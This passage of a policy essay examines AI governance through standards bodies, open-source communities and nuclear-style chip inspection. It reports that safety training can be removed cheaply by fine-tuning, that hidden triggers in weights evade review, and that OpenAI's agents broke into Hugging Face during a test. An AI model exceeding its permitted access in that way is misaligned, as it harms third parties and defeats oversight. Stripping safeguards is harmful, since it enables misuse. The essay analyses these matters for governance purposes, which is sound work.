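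The EU pays some groups to take part. The European trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards of every kind, and the consumer association ANEC, which has experts in all the AI working groups, receives an average of €1.37 million. These grants help, but the four funded organisations together get only about €4.2 million a year to work on standards for everything from AI to household products. One large AI company could easily spend more than that on AI standards alone.

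The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsibly produced wood, limits industry's influence through its voting rules. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, and each chamber has the same voting power however many members it has. An AI standards body could divide votes equally among chambers for developers, public-interest groups and independent researchers. It would also need to publish each researcher's employer and main clients, or companies could fill the researchers' chamber with people they pay.

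### Whether there is anything to standardise

Committees can standardise a plug because engineers agree on how to measure one. The European Commission checks that the tests in harmonised standards are reproducible and that the text leaves no room for arbitrary choices. When it reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, it found problems with the level of detail in their technical requirements.

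Those conditions are even harder to meet for frontier models. If a tester can't get a model to give instructions for a weapon, the model may lack the knowledge, or the tester may not have asked in the right way. A better prompt or a new tool can change the result even if the weights stay the same. Trager and colleagues called such testing an "emerging field" in 2023. Researchers have learned a lot since then, but they still can't reliably predict from a test how a model will behave once millions of people use it.

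This may be why a management standard came first. A committee can agree on which documents a company should keep without agreeing on what makes a model safe. Such documents have some value, especially after an accident, but people can easily take a certificate for good paperwork as proof that the product is safe.

Some useful rules can be adopted before the science improves. Developers could count training compute in the same way, protect weights to an agreed level, and report incidents in a common format. They could also report their safety tests in comparable terms, including how many attempts the testers made, which tools the model had, and how much access the developer allowed. A limit on dangerous abilities should come later, once different teams testing the same model get similar results. If a committee makes a weak test the standard too early, developers will train their models to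 pass it, and under a system like the EU's, passing may also give them legal protection.

### When ignoring a standard pays

Suppose a standard costs a developer *c* to follow, including sales lost through delay. If it ignores the standard, there is a chance *p* that someone finds out, and it then loses *L*. A developer that cares only about money follows the standard if

p × L > c.

With a network standard, the chance of discovery, *p*, is close to 1, because incompatible equipment fails as soon as someone plugs it in. But an unsafe model can work very well for its customers for years. If following a safety standard costs $2 billion and the penalty for violating it is losing a market worth $10 billion, a purely commercial developer will comply only if *p* is above 20%.

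In 2000 the IETF recommended that network operators block outgoing traffic with a forged sender's address, which attackers use to overwhelm other people's websites. Many operators still haven't installed this filter, even though it is simple and well understood, because they would pay for it while most of the benefit went to other networks. AI safety standards are similar in that they mostly benefit people other than the company that pays to follow them, whereas a company that adopts a standard plug benefits directly.

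Supporters of standards reply that governments and buyers can supply the missing incentive through market access, insurance and procurement. Market access is the strongest of these, because a law can keep a product that fails the standard out of a whole country. This increases *L* but does not change *p*, because inspectors still have to detect the violation.

Insurers might do some of that detection themselves. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped to start Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment, because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had insured. They had many fires to learn from and could afford to pay for each one. AI insurers can probably learn to price ordinary errors, such as a chatbot's bad advice, in the same way. But they have no record of AI catastrophes to base a premium on, and the largest would cost more than any insurer owns. A developer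 that expects such a catastrophe to bankrupt it has little reason to pay for full cover.

Procurement is the quickest way to arrange for a standard to be adopted. A government can put a safety standard into its next contract without a treaty or a new law, and a developer may find it simpler to apply the standard to all its customers than to maintain two versions of a model. But the government's influence depends on how much it buys, and it may be reluctant to reject the most capable model, particularly if its armed forces want it.

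All three usually take effect when a company sells something. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved, and a developer could also do great harm with a model it only uses internally. The data-centre licences that Trager and colleagues suggest would apply earlier, since an operator could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer. But a company such as Google trains models in its own data centres, so it would have to report on itself unless a regulator had its own way to check.

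## Governing shared code and models: open-source communities

Open-source communities write working software, whereas standards committees write documents and then need a way to get companies to follow them. The communities give their software away under licences that let anyone read the code, change it and pass on the result. Some people want communities to govern AI models in the same way, so that no company or government controls the models.

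The largest examples are Linux, Debian and Apache. Linux is the kernel, or core, of the operating system on most of the world's servers and every Android phone. Debian is a complete operating system that volunteers assemble from Linux and thousands of other free programs. The Apache Software Foundation is an American charity that hosts hundreds of projects, including a widely used web server.

### How people earn the right to change the code

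Anyone can propose a change to Linux, but very few people can approve one. A developer posts the change, called a patch, to a public mailing list, where others look for faults. The maintainer in charge of that part of the kernel accepts or rejects it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, a maintainer's acceptance doesn't guarantee that the patch will reach the official version, which Linus Torvalds controls. For each release, he takes new features for about two weeks, then normally accepts only fixes for the next six to ten weeks. Nobody elected Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991. He keeps his authority because other developers continue to use his version.

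Debian has a written constitution (Debian, 2022). Its voting members, called Developers, are volunteers who look after software packages or do other useful work. They elect a leader for one year, and can always vote for "none of the above". The leader appoints and can replace the people who admit and expel Developers, but can't overrule decisions they have made, which makes it harder for a leader to choose the electorate.

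Each Apache Software Foundation project invites people who have shown merit to become "committers", who can change its code directly. The foundation does not assume that merit in one project carries over to another. According to *No Jerks Allowed*, committers can veto a code change but not a release, so one person can't stop a project from publishing. A committee votes on each release. The foundation's *What makes Apache projects different* explains that this vote makes the release an act of the foundation rather than of the person who prepared it, which matters if somebody sues.

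### What the foundations own

Foundations usually own less than outsiders assume. Apache's board sets policy on licences, brands and infrastructure, but leaves technical direction to the projects. *Koha Shows We Need Foundations* describes how contributors keep the copyright in their code and give Apache permission to distribute it, while the foundation owns and enforces the trademarks. Debian can't hold property in most countries, so its money is held by outside organisations, which have no say in its decisions. Linus Torvalds owns the Linux trademark himself.

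A plan to put a powerful AI model "under a foundation" is incomplete until it specifies what the foundation would own. Owning the model's name would give the foundation much less control than owning the only copy of the weights or the computers that run them.

### How disputes end

Linus Torvalds settles disputes over Linux. In 2025 he dropped bcachefs, a file system, from Linux after repeated arguments with its developer, who had submitted new features during weeks reserved for bug fixes. The developer could still publish bcachefs separately.

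Debian has a Technical Committee of up to eight Developers, which rules only when attempts at consensus have failed or when the person responsible asks it to. It can't design a solution of its own. Overruling a Developer requires a majority of three to one. The Developers as a whole can overrule their leader by a simple majority and the committee by two to one. The quorum for these votes depends on the number of Developers, *n*:

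quorum = 3 × ½√n.

With 1,000 Developers, six can force a vote, but a proposal needs at least 48 supporters to pass. Eleven can suspend a leader's decision while a quick vote decides whether it should stand until the full vote.

In 2014 the committee split four to four over systemd, a program that starts the rest of the operating system. The chair's casting vote decided in favour of systemd, and the Developers later voted not to intervene. Some opponents then copied Debian, removed systemd and released the result as Devuan.

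### Forking as a check on leaders

Open-source licences give everyone the right to fork a project, which means copying its code and continuing without its leaders. A leader who ignores contributors may therefore lose them.

In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a popular database, replaced its open licence with a more restrictive one. Within days, developers from companies including Amazon, Google and Oracle had forked the last open version as Valkey, hosted by the Linux Foundation. Redis brought back an open licence in May 2025, and the fork was probably one reason. Valkey succeeded because large companies paid engineers to work on it. A fork that attracts no contributors soon falls behind, which protects good leaders from losing a project over a minor quarrel.

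### Whether the same conditions hold for models

Reviewers can read source code before they accept it. The xz case of 2024 shows why this matters and how someone can abuse a system that rewards merit. A person using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the overworked maintainer of xz, a compression tool, and then hid a back door in it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in took half a second too long and traced the delay to the malicious code before most Linux users had installed it.

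Freund could not have done the same with a model, because its billions of individual weights mean nothing to a reader. Researchers can test a model and identify some of what happens inside it, but they can't find a hidden instruction by reading through the weights. An attacker could make such an instruction take effect only in response to a rare phrase that no tester would think to try.

Software and AI models are both easy to copy. Contributors who fork a program get most of what they need to improve it, but people who copy a model's weights don't get the computers needed to train a successor. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through the company's servers. Llama users could keep their copies, but they had no practical way to build a model equivalent to Muse Spark. A company can therefore stop publishing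 weights without much fear that a fork will overtake it.

Fewer people can review models than code, because studying a large model takes expensive hardware as well as skill. Publishing the weights does let researchers study a model even if the company would not have chosen them. It also encourages a lot of experimentation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face platform hosted more than two million public models by 2025. But most of these are separate variants. A Linux maintainer can accept a good patch and reject a bad one, whereas a little extra training can change weights throughout a model, making it hard to keep only the useful changes.

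Software projects can also correct their mistakes. Old copies of a program stay in circulation, but most users want the fix because the fault endangers them. Someone who downloaded a model to write malicious software doesn't want a safer version, and nobody can make that person install it.

AI is now weakening this condition for ordinary software too. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code some time before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

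### The freedom to remove safety training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a small set of examples. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and the process cost less than $0.20. The British government's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen examples could still remove such safeguards in a few minutes.

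A software fork needs a community to maintain it, so a bad one usually fails. But one person can remove a model's safety training and use the result immediately, even if nobody else adopts it. The right to fork therefore restrains a model's publisher much less than it restrains the leader of a software project. Forking a model is also much more useful to criminals than forking software.

Gomes points out that GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own service. Keeping weights secret is therefore not enough if the company sells fine-tuning without checks. But the company can screen the training examples, monitor how customers use the fine-tuned model and close their accounts, which it cannot do when someone runs a copy on their own computer.

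### BigScience and BLOOM

The best-known attempt to build a large model as a community was BigScience, a year-long research workshop that began in 2021. Hugging Face coordinated it with French research institutions. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, but only hundreds worked directly on the results. They produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

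About 30 working groups, each with its own chairs, covered subjects such as data, languages and model design. Members could join several groups. The groups mostly made decisions by discussion, under a shared ethical charter. A much smaller engineering team ran the final training. The French state supplied the computing power through a grant worth about €3 million on its Jean Zay supercomputer, where training used 384 chips for three and a half months in 2022.

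Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, and then by six. BLOOM's training used 366 billion tokens, so the total was

6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about fifteen times as much as BLOOM. Its rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about 170 times BLOOM's total.

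BigScience published BLOOM in July 2022 under a "responsible AI" licence. Anyone could download and alter the model, but the licence banned certain uses, such as giving medical advice or spreading falsehoods to harm people. Anyone who passed on an altered version had to impose the same bans. A court might enforce these terms against a known company, but they were of little use against an anonymous user. The bans also meant that BLOOM was not open source under the usual definition, which allows no restrictions on use.

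BLOOM performed worse in English than the best closed models, and smaller open-weight models from companies soon overtook it. Some of BigScience's organisers went on to BigCode, a similar collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, which released a model for writing code in 2023. BigScience did not train a larger successor to BLOOM to compete with the leading developers.

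BigScience succeeded where volunteers could supply what it needed, including knowledge of languages that companies neglected and careful documentation of the data. Linux mainly needed labour, which its contributors could provide, but BigScience also needed a government's supercomputer from the start. A community that wanted to repeat the project at the frontier would therefore need a sponsor willing to pay hundreds of times as much, and that sponsor could set conditions.

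### Protocols under neutral foundations

Since 2025, AI companies have given shared protocols, rather than their leading models, to open-source foundations. In December of that year the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation to host software for AI agents. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) describes the first three projects:

- Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to data and other programs. Developers had already published more than 10,000 MCP servers, which are the programs that offer such connections.
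- OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for written instructions to agents that work on code.
- The payments company Block gave goose, a program for building and running agents.

In August 2026 the foundation took in Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to find one another and delegate tasks. The foundation had more than 250 members by then, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), up from 49 in its launch announcement. In October it reached ten projects, with contributions from Alibaba as well as American companies (Agentic AI Foundation (2026)). The Linux Foundation also received TRACE, a format for recording what an agent did, and under which rules, so that others can check. AMD, Intel and Microsoft helped to develop it, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの監査証拠を標準化 特定クラウドに依存しないオープン仕様「TRACE」* (2026).

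Protocols meet conditions for open-source governance that models do not. A protocol is text that any competent engineer can read, and a small company can implement it without a data centre. Maintainers can correct a mistake in the next version. Users want their systems to work together, so they have a reason to adopt that version, and few want to fork the protocol. Companies that donate protocols also give up very little. Anthropic, for example, benefits when more programs can connect to Claude, and it keeps Claude's weights. A company that gave away its best model would lose its main product.

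The host foundations are more neutral between companies than between countries. The first Technical Committee of the Agentic AI Foundation had one representative from each of the eight companies in the top membership tier, all American. These seats came with membership, whereas Apache gives individuals authority for their work. Huawei joined in February 2026, but in a lower tier. Linux is subject to American law, and in October 2024 its maintainers removed about a dozen Russian colleagues from their posts to comply with sanctions. An international body that wanted to host protocols for rival states would need protection from this kind of pressure, perhaps through a treaty with its host country.

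### The case for and against open weights

Supporters of open weights see publication as a form of governance, because outsiders can check a developer's claims and no company can cut off a country, a hospital or a critic that already has a copy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

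Open weights reduce dependence on the leading companies, but they do not give everyone equal power. A company with a million chips can run far more copies of a published model than a university with a hundred.

The benefit of keeping a model secret depends on how soon an open model matches it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so it could be nearly eight months. For hacking ability, UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI later estimated the hacking gap at six to seven months. If these figures are right, restricting access to a dangerous closed model gives defenders roughly four to eight months to prepare,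 provided that open developers keep publishing their models.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restrictions alone may make the world less safe. Most countries can't train a leading model, so open weights are one of their few ways to get AI they control. If governments block open weights without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and foreign providers that are harder to supervise. He would let weights circulate, build safeguards into the chips that run them, and have an international agency oversee the system.

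Gomes's evidence for this displacement is indirect. He cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned public AI tools. The first concerns export controls on hardware and the second concerns workplace rules, so neither shows what happens when a developer decides not to publish a model. He also compares model weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to contain in the 1990s. But programmers elsewhere could write their own encryption software, while very few organisations could recreate an unpublished frontier model.

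Gomes's argument is stronger on restrictions in a single country. An American ban would not stop Moonshot or Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM, from publishing models, so a limit on the most dangerous releases would need China's agreement. His own solution also has a gap, because older chips lack the safeguards he proposes and would keep working for years. Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, so he is closer to his opponents than his paper's title suggests.

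Most models can't do catastrophic harm, so deciding whether to publish them is easier. The benefits are large, and the community can live with the models' faults. When a model might do catastrophic harm, the need for scrutiny is a weaker reason to publish it, because a developer can first give selected outsiders access to the weights on secure computers. It can still publish the weights later, but it can't withdraw them once they are public. A vote of contributors wouldn't be a good way to decide either. Debian's Developers have to use the system they vote for, but a misused model could harm people who have never heard of the project.

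A developer that plans to publish a model should test it with its safety training removed, because attackers will use that version. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and also trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The model's capabilities in these tests have to fall well short of any danger threshold, because people will find better tools and training methods for the published weights long after the test.

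## Checking that members comply: the nuclear inspection model

A government that limits its own AI developers will want evidence that other governments are doing the same. The usual model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear facilities for more than sixty years. Its work depends on inspectors having something to count and on governments acting when the count is wrong. Getting governments to act has often been the harder part. Inspectors could also count AI chips, at least for the next few years.

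### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They follow uranium and plutonium because obtaining enough of either is the hardest step in making a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how they work:

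1. The state declares its nuclear facilities and gives the agency their designs.
2. Each operator keeps accounts of the nuclear material that it holds, receives and ships.
3. The agency seals containers and installs cameras, so that inspectors need not measure again what nobody has touched.
4. Inspectors compare the accounts with what is on the site. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Some visits come at random times with a day's notice.
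5. If the figures disagree, the agency asks the state to explain and may measure again or request more access.
6. If doubts remain, the agency's board, on which 35 states sit, votes on whether the state has broken its agreement.
7. The board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The treaty sets no penalties, so governments decide what happens next.

The agency can report that it is unable to confirm peaceful use without having to prove that a state is building a weapon, which leaves the state to clear up the doubt. Even false declarations are useful, because a detailed lie is easier to catch. For example, Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, but the purpose listed in the shipping documents was acid filtration.

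The accounts for each facility rest on simple arithmetic:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and ends with 514 kg has 6 kg unaccounted for. Whether that matters depends on the "significant quantity", the agency's estimate of how much material one bomb requires, which is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, the agency counts only the uranium-235, the type that bombs need and that enrichment concentrates. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium. If critics are right that these figures are two to eight times too high, the missing 6 kg of plutonium would be enough for a bomb.

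Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the agency wants at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. Checking accounts alone can't achieve this at a large plant. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its figures could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also need seals, cameras and design checks.

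This verification is cheap by military standards. The agency budgeted about $150 million for it in 2022, and shortly before that it carried out about 2,900 inspections a year. It employs roughly 2,500 people, but only a few hundred are inspectors.

### Failures to detect and failures to enforce

Inspectors learned only after the Gulf War of 1991 that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to those they had been visiting. Their agreement with Iraq covered declared facilities and gave them little means of looking elsewhere. The negotiators who designed such agreements had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plants.

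Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. States can choose whether to accept it, and many have not.

The first inspections in North Korea, in 1992, detected that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy then failed to stop its nuclear programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

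Both kinds of failure have occurred in Iran. It built secret facilities that the agency learned about mainly from intelligence services. Inspectors later used their powers under the Additional Protocol and found uranium particles at three undeclared sites. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran shut the inspectors out.

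According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium in November 2026. Since the uranium is enriched to as much as 60%, the stock contains up to

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

significant quantities. Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»* likewise says that it would be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. That doesn't mean Iran is building them. As Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out, being unable to verify material is a gap in the agency's knowledge and not evidence of diversion.

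The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two months later, Russia and China joined Iran in declaring that full inspections could resume only after military attacks and threats ended, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Russia and China can each veto any action by the Security Council.

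The agency has done best at declared facilities. Baker found no known case of a state trying to take a significant quantity from a facility under safeguards. But seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty, and the most advanced programmes usually relied on secret facilities. The Additional Protocol has no known major failure, but hardly any state has tried to run a secret weapons programme under it, so its good record is weak evidence that it works. An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble finding secret facilities if it could inspect only declared data centres. From the beginning, it would need the right to receive tips and visit undeclared sites.

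### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997, is a closer model for AI in one respect, because much of its routine work takes place at private factories that make ordinary products. It also watched its members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in 2023. American chemical companies had helped shape inspection rules they could accept. But in the 1990s, according to Belfield, American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. The biological weapons treaty still has no inspectorate.

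Any member of the OPCW can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but no member is known to have used this right. Demanding one is a public accusation, and the accuser may turn out to be wrong. An AI agency should therefore be able to order such inspections itself. OPCW members were also slow to punish Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. They suspended its vote only in 2021.

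### What inspectors would count

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. Belfield compares a large training run to uranium enrichment, since both need scarce equipment, a lot of electricity and months of work. Only about one in 400,000 chips made is the kind he has in mind, so a register could ignore the chips in phones, cars and home computers. The supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. One to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 companies make each item on the main nuclear export control list.

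Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because they come in whole units and each can carry its own number. Inspectors can also check a random sample. If *M* of the *N* chips on a site's register are missing and an inspector looks for *n* of them, the chance of noticing is about

1 − (1 − M/N)ⁿ.

If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 registered chips are missing, inspectors who look for 230 chips picked at random from the register have a 90% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

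Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, which is the harder problem. Uranium in a sealed container isn't being made into a weapon, but a chip in its declared location could still be working on a forbidden model. An AI agency would have to verify how chips are used as well as where they are, and nuclear accounting offers little help with verifying use.

### A training run that shrinks

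Suppose that governments want to control training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips.

The table shows how many chips would produce an equally capable model in 100 days if better algorithms and data made training three or six times as efficient each year.

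| Years from now | Threefold yearly improvement | Sixfold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| 1 | 48,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 670 |

The threefold rate is close to the estimate Ho and colleagues cite. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further. The amount of material needed for a bomb does not shrink in this way because physics sets a minimum, so the IAEA can use the same 8 kg figure for decades.

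The run in the example would fall below Trager and colleagues' licensing limit of 1,000 chips after about four and a half years at the threefold rate, or less than three years at the sixfold rate. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to supervise many more companies, universities and hospitals.

Sampling registered chips would remain practical for longer. If the world had 20 million of them, inspectors would need to check a sample of about 320 to have a 90% chance of detecting that chips were missing if 145,000 were gone, and about 11,500 if only 4,000 were. For comparison, the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year. Finding small, undeclared data centres is harder.

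Chip inspections therefore give governments a few years of control over each new level of capability. This is still useful, because the newest models will probably continue to need very large clusters, and defenders can use the time to prepare. But inspectors couldn't check compliance with a treaty that permanently banned everyone from having a particular capability.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel keep the threshold current by tracking a broad set of capability tests and lowering the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier score with less compute. The panel would have to work quickly, because at the threefold rate, a threshold left unrevised for two years lets through models that would once have needed nine times as much compute.

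### Baker's case for verifying chips

Baker did his research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He proposes that AI chips carry built-in mechanisms that let inspectors check how developers have used the chips, such as a log that shows if anyone has altered it. He builds on a design by Yonadav Shavit in which a chip would occasionally save a record of the model's weights. The developer would later have to show inspectors a permitted training run that accounts for that record.

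Baker lists the objections that held up nuclear inspections and asks whether each would be worse for AI:

- Secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted warheads through a soft cover that hid their design. Data centres are less sensitive than that, provided that somebody develops a method of checking chips that doesn't expose code or data.
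- Cost. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, which inspectors could visit without making many more trips than the IAEA does. Even if AI chips produced the entire world economy, he calculates, interruptions would cost 0.006% of output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections.
- Lack of precedent. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors and a few small plants, and governments widened its powers as they got used to it.

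Baker concludes that, with the right preparations, each difficulty would be no greater than one that states have already overcome. I find this persuasive on cost, but less so on the other difficulties. One of the preparations is to invent secure and affordable chip mechanisms, which is most of the technical problem. States also faced the earlier difficulties in different treaties over several decades, while under an ambitious AI treaty they would have to accept similar ones all at once. Baker also expects states to be less willing to pay for verification while they treat AI security as a low priority.

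### Belfield's agency and the chips behind it

Belfield says what would happen to a state that failed inspection, a question Baker leaves open. His proposed International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. It would inspect companies and data centres, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would certify governments.

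The agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which test models and could agree on common methods. Its monitors would first compare what companies publish with what they promised, then try remote checks on chips, and finally inspect the largest data centres. Belfield points out that the IAEA adopted its standard inspection agreement thirteen years after it was founded, but an AI agency may not have that much time.

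A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency. Under it, states that make advanced chips or the equipment for them would export large quantities only to countries the agency had found compliant, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits nuclear exports to countries under safeguards. Belfield thinks the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough to make the agreement work. The register could start with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), and auditors would then trace chips from one owner to the next.

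Later, chips could help to prove their location. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded message and time the reply, which can't travel faster than light. Light takes more than 50 milliseconds to travel 8,000 km and back, so the difference in reply time between a chip in China and one in Europe would be far larger than the few microseconds Belfield gives, and the check should be easier than he suggests.

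The agreement would correct a serious weakness of nuclear safeguards, since exporters could stop deliveries without waiting for the Security Council. Losing access would soon hurt a country, because AI chips go out of date quickly. But the penalty works only on countries that import chips, so it could not discipline the United States, whose companies design most of them. Belfield also expects the agency to begin without China, so neither of the two leading AI powers would face much pressure from it. And as training becomes more efficient, countries will be able to use chips they already own to reach capabilities that once required new ones.

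### Proposals since 2025

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using chips to prevent forbidden training as well as record it. Their "Compute Pause Button" combines chip registers and production quotas with hardware that enforces a ceiling on training compute or stops working when its licence expires. They take most of these mechanisms from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they acknowledge that the hardware is not ready.

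Licences are better than logs in one respect, because they can prevent a violation instead of revealing it afterwards, which is especially useful when a training run takes only 100 days. But they also give the issuer the power to switch off other people's computers. Before any state installed such chips, an agreement would have to settle who issues the licences and how many parties must consent to a refusal. The off-switches in MacAskill's plan for AGI raise the same question of control.

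Baker returned to the subject in 2025 with Miles Brundage and others. Besides security features in chips, they considered monitoring devices attached from outside and checks that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. Outside devices are attractive because each side could build its own and wouldn't have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, a check that relies on people and has a precedent in arms control. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet monitors, 30 at a site, lived beside the other country's missile factories and examined what came out, without going inside. The AI evaluators would see much more, but they would be there at the company's invitation, whereas the missile monitors had a treaty right to stay.

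### Whether anyone can inspect software

Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) quotes Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, who says that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI is technically almost impossible. He argues that the best work is secret, and that the technology has many users and fits into countless other systems. He is right about a comprehensive ban, because no inspectorate could search every computer for a file, and inspectors who found one copy of a model's weights couldn't tell from it how many others exist or where they are.

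Belfield replies that inspectors should monitor training, which needs expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, rather than the finished weights file. This works for a limit on very large training runs. It doesn't address weights that are already public or stolen, so a treaty based on inspection also needs strict security for the weights of every model above the threshold. Monitoring chips still helps somewhat after a leak, because running millions of copies of a model takes a lot of computing power.

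Chips also give off no radiation. Inspectors in Iran found uranium particles on surfaces long after the work had stopped, but a data centre leaves no such trace once its owner removes the chips. A large data centre is easy to detect while it is running. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 145,000 chips draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. But 4,000 chips draw less than 6 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary factories. As training becomes more efficient and needs fewer chips, satellites and electricity records will become less useful, and inspectors will depend more on sales records and whistleblowers.

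Private companies hold the capability in AI, as critics point out, but this matters less for inspection than for reaching an agreement. The IAEA already inspects commercial power plants, and the OPCW inspects commercial chemical plants. In both cases, the state joins the treaty and then requires its companies to keep records and admit inspectors. A government should not sign a treaty that depends on its AI companies' cooperation unless it can compel them to cooperate.

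The fear that inspectors will learn secrets is more serious. Nuclear inspectors travel with escorts, hosts check their equipment, and the IAEA said in 1998 that nobody had ever substantiated a leak of safeguards information. But in AI a short description of a training method may be worth billions of dollars, and an inspector can remember it. Hatz reports that Ding, who studied American help with nuclear safety in Russia and China, found that more complex technologies required more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Letting inspectors judge whether a model is safe therefore requires much more trust than letting them look only for chip numbers.

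Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, The Business Times reports. Whether or not that is fair, a list of declared data centres would also show an attacker where to strike. Under the "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a state would be reluctant to disclose where its chips are, so governments may have to choose between relying on sabotage and relying on inspection. A treaty could at least forbid attacks on declared sites, though Iran's experience will make that promise harder to believe.

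### What inspectors could do now

| Task | Possible now | Needs new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Know who owns the chips | Collect sales records and register chip numbers | Chips that reliably prove their location |
| Confirm that chips are where the owner says | Visit and check a random sample | Remote checks that replace most visits |
| Find undeclared data centres | Use satellite images, electricity records and tips | A reliable way to find small sites |
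| Know what the chips are doing | Interview staff, read company records, station evaluators on site | Logs that inspectors can trust and that keep code secret |
| Judge whether a model is dangerous | Run today's tests with the developer's help | Tests that give different teams the same result |
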